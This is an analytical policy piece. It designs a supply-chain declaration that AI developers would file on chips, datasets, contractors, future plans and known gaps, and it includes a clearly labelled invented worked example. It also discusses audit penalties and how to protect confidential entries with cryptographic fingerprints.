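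Companies that buy minerals have more experience asking suppliers about their own suppliers. The Responsible Minerals Initiative's *MRT Introduction* offers free templates on which a company names the smelters in its supply chain, using a reference list of facilities at the "pinch point". Companies send the completed forms to their customers, not to the initiative, so the initiative can't compare one company's answers with another's. According to Intel's *Conflict Minerals Reporting Template*, the forms also help identify new smelters, which may then undergo an audit.

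A reference list with standard numbers would work well for chip makers and large cloud hosts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Data vendors are too numerous and short-lived for such a list to stay complete.

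ISO/IEC 17050, the international standard for a supplier's declaration of conformity, is useful mainly as a model for the signature page. In such a declaration, a manufacturer takes responsibility for a product meeting particular requirements. The declaration identifies the issuer, the product, the requirements, the date, the signatory and any limits on validity. The second part of the standard covers the supporting documents that the issuer keeps. A developer couldn't properly use the standard to declare that its data is "responsibly sourced" without naming the requirements that the data meets.

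### The declaration, field by field

| Part | What the developer enters | What could prove it wrong | Nearest existing form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Entity | Legal name; affiliates; any lessor or broker that obtains inputs for it | Company registers; sellers' customer lists | ISO/IEC 17050, for the issuer only |
| 2. Chips | Type, serial number, site, network, owner, host | A random count; the host's records | MIRI's draft; Krawec |
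| 3. Movements | Receipts, transfers, repairs and disposals since the last declaration | Delivery lists; recyclers' certificates | MIRI's draft |
| 4. Use | Chip-days spent on training, research and customers, or idle; each large training run | Job logs; power records | MIRI's draft, for training runs |
| 5. Datasets | Maker, seller, method and date of acquisition, licence, fingerprint, models and stages that used it | The seller's records; receipts; re-run training segments | G7 Cybersecurity Working Group |
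| 6. Contractors | Name, tier, task, work location, access to models, payments, audit right | Bank statements; contracts; workers | None; CISA for covering every tier |
| 7. Plans | Orders, leases and new sites for the next 12 months | Suppliers' order books; building permits | Additional Protocol |
| 8. Gaps | What the developer doesn't know, couldn't get or is withholding | Gaps that the auditor finds | CISA |

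Part 1 has to cover more than subsidiaries, or it could miss companies like the bank-financed one that will lease Broadcom chips to Anthropic. It should include any company that buys, rents or holds inputs for the developer.

Part 2 needs separate boxes for "owner" and "host" because these may be different parties, and their records can contradict each other. A developer may own chips in someone else's building, or rent chips that the building's operator has leased from a bank. If the developer can't get serial numbers for rented chips, it should enter the contract number and the quantity, and the host should send the serial numbers to the verifier.

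Part 3 links each declaration to the previous one. The number of chips at the start of a declaration must equal the number at the end of the last one. A developer that wants to drop 2,000 chips from its list therefore has to invent a sale or a disposal, which the supposed buyer or recycler can deny.

Part 4 lets the auditor compare the declared work with the declared chips. Belfield suggests giving auditors ongoing, anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres, which inspection findings should then match. A developer's quarterly figures should match these reports too.

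For datasets, the developer should name both the seller and the maker. CISA replaced "supplier name" with "component producer" in its own list because people were unsure whether "supplier" meant the distributor. An AI auditor needs both names, because the seller has the invoice and the maker knows how the data was made. The developer should choose the method of acquisition from a fixed list: crawled, downloaded, licensed, bought, commissioned, collected from users, generated by a model, or acquired with another company. If the developer can answer in free text, the auditor will again get vague descriptions such as "diverse domains and content types".

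Developers remove duplicates and reformat files before training, which changes a dataset's fingerprint. The declaration therefore needs one fingerprint of the dataset as it arrived, which the vendor can match against its own copy, and another of the dataset as it was used in training, which the verifier can match against the training transcript. The developer also has to keep the program that turned the first version into the second.

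Among the contractor fields, "audit right" should give the clause number and expiry date, because a plain "yes" could refer to a right that has expired. "Work location" means where the people work, which is often in a different country from the vendor's registered office. Wages, labour law and export controls all depend on where the work is done.

An honest plan can turn out wrong, so part 7 is mostly useful a year later, when the auditor compares it with what the developer bought. When the developer files the declaration, the auditor can at least check that the chips on order match the planned sites and power.

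Developers will be tempted to report no gaps in part 8, but a company with 200 suppliers that does so probably hasn't looked for any. If an auditor's own checks find 12 gaps and the developer had already declared nine of them, the developer knows its supply chain fairly well. If it had declared only one, the auditor should trust the other seven parts less and take larger samples.

### Known, confirmed, or sought without success

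Most forms have one box for an answer, and a developer will put a fact it has checked and a supplier's unsupported promise into the same kind of box. A supply-chain declaration should have separate wording for each:

- "We counted the chips at this site on 28 September and hold 12,000."
- "Our host confirmed in writing on 2 October that we were renting 38,000 chips on 30 September. We have not counted them."
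- "We asked our broker on 4, 11 and 18 September which data centre holds our 6,000 chips. It refused, citing a confidentiality agreement. We offered to let it tell the auditor instead, and it refused that too."

The developer takes responsibility for the number in the first statement. In the second, it is responsible only for reporting the supplier's answer accurately, and in the third, only for having made the effort. An auditor can check the third by reading the letters and asking the supplier whether it received them.

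The contract should define "reasonable effort", because otherwise a developer could send one email and claim that was enough. A fair minimum would be two written requests to a named person, an offer of a confidential way to respond, and a search of public records. For a vendor that handles dangerous biology, the developer should also have to escalate the request to a senior executive before giving up.

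CISA's distinction between "unknown" and "withheld" suggests a fourth wording, for facts the developer has but isn't disclosing: "We know who wrote this dataset and are withholding the name until the vendor consents." Two rules in the CISA guidance also suit an AI audit. Recipients may treat a list as incomplete if its author withholds essential information, and the author should have a process for answering questions about redacted security information.

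A label also has to show each company a claim has passed through. If a vendor tells the developer that its subcontractor vouches for the workers' qualifications, the entry should read "the vendor reports that its subcontractor told it this". Otherwise the auditor will take a remark by a recruiter two companies away as something the vendor confirmed.

### Thresholds and tiers

MIRI's draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s. By its calculation, 16 such chips would need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>, so 10<sup>25</sup> would take about twenty years. An auditor concerned with 10<sup>25</sup> operations can therefore ignore a single exempt cluster, but a developer could move 200 of them, with 3,200 chips in total, into one building. A developer could leave small clusters out of the list of serial numbers if it declared their total,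 for instance "1,100 chips in 90 offices and laboratories", so that the auditor would notice if the total tripled.

Thresholds for datasets and contractors need to be based on kind rather than size, for the reasons given in the discussion of coverage. The declaration can list a public web crawl as one entry, however large, while each purchased dataset gets its own.

It is harder to decide how many tiers of suppliers a declaration should cover. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* (2026) explains that the old American guidance required listing only top-level components, while the new version requires listing all components, at any depth. This is feasible for software because a program can trace many of the components automatically, but no program can determine from a set of graded answers which agency recruited the graders.

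A workable rule would be to declare all first-tier suppliers and, below that tier, any firm whose people did the work, handled dangerous material or could open an unreleased model. A vendor that doesn't want its customer to see its subcontractors could send a list of them directly to the verifier. CISA accepts linked lists only if the recipient can open every one, and an auditor should require the same access.

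### Timing, signatures and publication

Under MIRI's draft, governments would file their first chip register within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. A quarterly update seems right for a developer's chips too. The developer should issue new dataset entries with each model release, which is how CISA treats software. It could then sign a complete declaration once a year.

Some events can't wait for the next quarterly update and need their own notice:

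- the start of any training run above 10<sup>25</sup> operations
- a transfer of 100 or more chips
- a new host, broker or leasing company
- a new contractor with access to unreleased models
- a supplier's withdrawal of an audit right
- the discovery of a material error

MIRI's draft is much stricter. Governments would have to give 14 days' notice of every planned chip transfer and wait for approval. They would also have to report any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations in advance, with all the code and data. A company that replaces several broken chips a day could hardly work under the first rule, and fingerprints deposited before the run would serve most of the purpose of the second. But the draft's rule that broken chips count as working until an inspector has overseen their destruction is easy to follow and worth copying. A developer could keep its broken chips in a locked cage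 until the auditor's next visit.

The chief executive can't know whether a particular chip is in Ohio, so the heads of computing, data and purchasing should each sign the part they run. A senior executive should also sign a statement that they made a proper search and that nobody told them to leave anything out. ISO/IEC 17050 recommends that the person who reviews the evidence not be the person who signs. A digital signature protects the file afterwards, but Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026) notes that a signature shows only that a list is genuine and unaltered. CISA's elements don't cover full verification of the contents.

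The public version could list the main companies, rounded chip totals, the number of datasets acquired by each method, and the numbers of contractors and unresolved gaps. Serial numbers, vendor names and contract terms would go to the verifier in confidence. Anything that would directly help a competitor or a thief, such as the data itself, should stay on the developer's premises. The developer should publish a fingerprint of the confidential version so that nobody can quietly replace it after an incident.

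### Mistakes and lies

If the penalty for an honest mistake is the same as for a lie, a developer that finds a mistake will be tempted to hide it. American customs law handles this well. An importer that makes a false statement faces the highest maximum penalty for fraud, a lower one for gross negligence and the lowest for ordinary negligence. The importer usually pays much less if it reports the problem before learning of an investigation.

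An audit contract could follow the same steps. If the developer corrected an error on its own, the auditor would only record it. If the auditor found a careless error, the developer would pay for the auditor to check a larger sample of similar entries. If the developer deliberately concealed something, the auditor would refuse to give an opinion, inform the board and, where the law or the contract allows, tell the regulator.

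Intent is difficult to prove, but the direction of the errors gives a clue. Honest errors are more likely to make a chip total too low than too high, because people forget items. Ten errors that all lower the total are therefore weaker evidence of intent than they would be if honest errors were equally likely in either direction, in which case this would happen only about once in a thousand cases. A better test is to compare error rates in the sensitive and routine parts of the declaration. A developer that omits 2% of its office-software vendors but 30% of its biology vendors should have to explain the difference.

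### A worked example

The following declaration is an illustration. Tarnbrook AI, its suppliers and all the numbers are invented. The declaration covers the third quarter of 2026 and shows 14 entries from a document that would have thousands.

| Entry | What Tarnbrook declares | Basis | Can a verifier confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Affiliates | Three subsidiaries and a leasing company that banks own | Known | Partly: registers won't show informal arrangements |
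| 2. Own chips | 12,000 H100s at one site in Ohio, by serial number | Known | Yes: random count |
| 3. Movements | 10,400 at the start + 2,100 received − 500 destroyed = 12,000 | Known | Yes: seller's list and destruction certificates |
| 4. Rented chips | 38,000 H100s from Host A | Supplier confirmed | Yes, if Host A admits the verifier |
| 5. Brokered chips | 6,000 H100s through Broker B, location unknown | Sought, not obtained | Partly: payments support the number, and the location is unknown |
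| 6. Use | 5.1 million chip-days: 2.1 million training, 1.3 million research, 1.4 million customers, 0.3 million idle | Known | Partly: no independent logs for Broker B's chips |
| 7. News archive | 40 billion tokens, licensed until 2029, used in pretraining | Known | Yes: publisher, files and re-run segments |
| 8. Virology answers | 60,000 answers from Vendor C, which says its own staff wrote them | Supplier confirmed | Partly: payroll and interviews |
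| 9. Synthetic text | 900 billion tokens from another company's open-weight model | Known | Partly: the verifier can rerun prompts but not see what that model learned from |
| 10. Inherited data | Three datasets from a start-up bought in 2023, whose purchase records are lost | Sought, not obtained | Only on trust |
| 11. Contractors | 46 firms, paid $180 million in the past year; 31 contracts with an audit right | Known | Yes: contracts and bank statements |
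| 12. Subcontractors | 38 firms named theirs; eight firms, paid $27 million, refused | Supplier confirmed; sought, not obtained | Partly: audit rights and interviews |
| 13. Plans | 20,000 more chips and 40 megawatts by September 2027 | Known | Partly: orders and permits, but not intentions |
| 14. Completeness | "We know of no other supplier or cluster" | Known | Only on trust, though a search could disprove it |

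A verifier could count 50,000 of Tarnbrook's 56,000 chips, or 89%, with Host A's help, but the other 6,000 are almost twice the goal quantity of 3,200. A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes about 290,000 chip-days, so those 6,000 chips could finish one in 48 days, well within the quarter. The auditor should press Broker B, and qualify the opinion if it still refuses. If Tarnbrook had been allowed to report only the total, nobody outside the company would have known to ask about these chips.

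Entry 8, the virology answers, deserves more of the auditor's time than entry 9, the synthetic dataset, although entry 9 is much larger. The virology answers may contain dangerous material, and Tarnbrook has only Vendor C's word about who wrote them. The auditor could trace twenty answers to the people who wrote them and phone some of those people.

Further questions are unlikely to help with the inherited datasets, because the people who bought the data have left and the records are gone. Tarnbrook could still search the files for stolen books, or stop using the datasets. The entry is candid, but an auditor can still decline to vouch for the data.

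### How declarations go wrong

One danger is that a declaration becomes too long. If Tarnbrook had 214 datasets, the ten G7 dataset fields alone would require 2,140 answers. People who have to write that many answers start pasting them in, and auditors stop reading them. A declaration should therefore have few fields for ordinary inputs and more for sensitive ones.

A bill of materials generated by software can have every required field filled in and still contain little information about the model. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, all with more than 100 downloads. The tool scored each one out of 100 for completeness. All of them had every required field, such as a version and a serial number, but they averaged only 19.5% on the fields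 drawn from a model's documentation, such as its datasets, limitations and safety risks. The average total score was 54.3, and the highest was 68.7.

Twenty of the 100 points were for the required fields, which the tool filled every time. The score also measures whether a field has an entry, not whether the entry is true. Hugging Face hosts models from all kinds of publishers, and Erfan and colleagues used only public information, so a leading developer with a legal department should do much better. The results are still a good reason not to accept "100% of mandatory fields completed" as evidence of anything.

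KRYTAR's *Conflict Minerals Reporting Template (CMRT)* (2021), completed by a small electronics company in California, has 36 smelter entries but only 30 different identification numbers. The same Mexican refinery appears as both "Caridad" and "La Caridad". The best argument for standard identification numbers is that they make such duplicates easy to spot. Without them, an AI developer might list one cloud host under two names and count its chips twice.

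The form also lists Republic Metals, a Miami refiner that had filed for bankruptcy in 2018. KRYTAR may still have had parts containing its metal, or a supplier may have been resending an old list every year. A reader could judge which was more likely if each entry had a date showing when someone last checked it.

KRYTAR reported that 100% of its relevant suppliers had responded to its survey. The response rate is a useful field in a declaration, and Tarnbrook's would be 38 out of 46. But it only measures whether suppliers replied, and they can reply by copying what their own suppliers sent them. To detect this, an auditor can search for identical sentences in different vendors' answers. If nine data vendors all promise that they "maintain robust provenance controls throughout the data lifecycle", the auditor should ask each for the purchase record behind a specific file.

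Auditors can't test every field in a declaration. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group suggests listing a model's known weaknesses, for example, but if one is missing, an auditor may not be able to tell whether the developer knew about it. Asking whether data suppliers are reputable would be worse, because the answer is a matter of opinion. It would be better to ask whether any data supplier has been sued over its sources since 2023, since court records could contradict the answer.

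The declaration should still include a few entries that auditors cannot test, but only a few, and it should mark them as unverified statements by management. No auditor can confirm that Tarnbrook knows of no other supplier, for example, but an executive who has signed a statement to that effect will find it harder to claim a misunderstanding later.

### Would it be a gift to spies?

A foreign intelligence agency that obtained a complete declaration would learn where the chips are, which vendors can log in and which datasets the developer values enough to buy. Most of this information already exists, but it is scattered across purchasing systems, contracts and data-centre records, and putting it in one file makes it much easier to steal. The vendor list may be the most dangerous part, since Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's systems through outside software.

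Cryptographic fingerprints make a stolen declaration less dangerous. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends "binding" a dataset to its entry with an identifier and a cryptographic link instead of including the raw data, so someone who steals the declaration doesn't get the virology answers.

The same method can protect the list of chips. Tarnbrook would compute a fingerprint of each of its 12,000 chip entries, combine the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprint each pair, and repeat this until only one was left. It would give the verifier that last fingerprint. When the verifier asked for entry 7,316, Tarnbrook would reveal it along with about 14 of the intermediate fingerprints, which is enough to recalculate the last one. If Tarnbrook had changed the entry in the meantime, the result wouldn't match. The verifier could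 check 100 chips this way without holding the other 11,900 entries.

Plain fingerprints can still reveal the entries behind them. Serial numbers are short and follow patterns, so a thief could compute the fingerprint of every possible number and look for matches. Anyone with a copy of a published book could also test whether it was on the dataset list. The usual remedy is to add a secret random number to each entry before computing its fingerprint. But then a chip seller can't match its own list against the developer's unless both use the same secret, which the verifier would have to arrange and protect.

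The rest of the protection comes from disclosing information in stages. The verifier would start with totals and the single fingerprint, then ask for a random sample of entries. It would read a full list only if it found a discrepancy, and could do so at the developer's office. MIRI's draft has similar rules for training data: supervised access, a log of who looked at what, safeguards against copying, and a ban on inspectors taking storage devices away.

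These precautions suit datasets and serial numbers better than addresses, because an inspector has to know where a building is to visit it. Disclosing the largest sites reveals little, since they can usually be found already in satellite images and local newspapers. Disclosing small sites and vendor names is still a real risk. The verifier could keep those lists on a computer with no network connection, or leave a sealed copy with the developer and hold its fingerprint. A developer worried about a hostile government might still refuse to give the lists to an international inspectorate in which that government has a seat. It has less reason to refuse an audit firm that reads them at the developer's office and takes away only notes.
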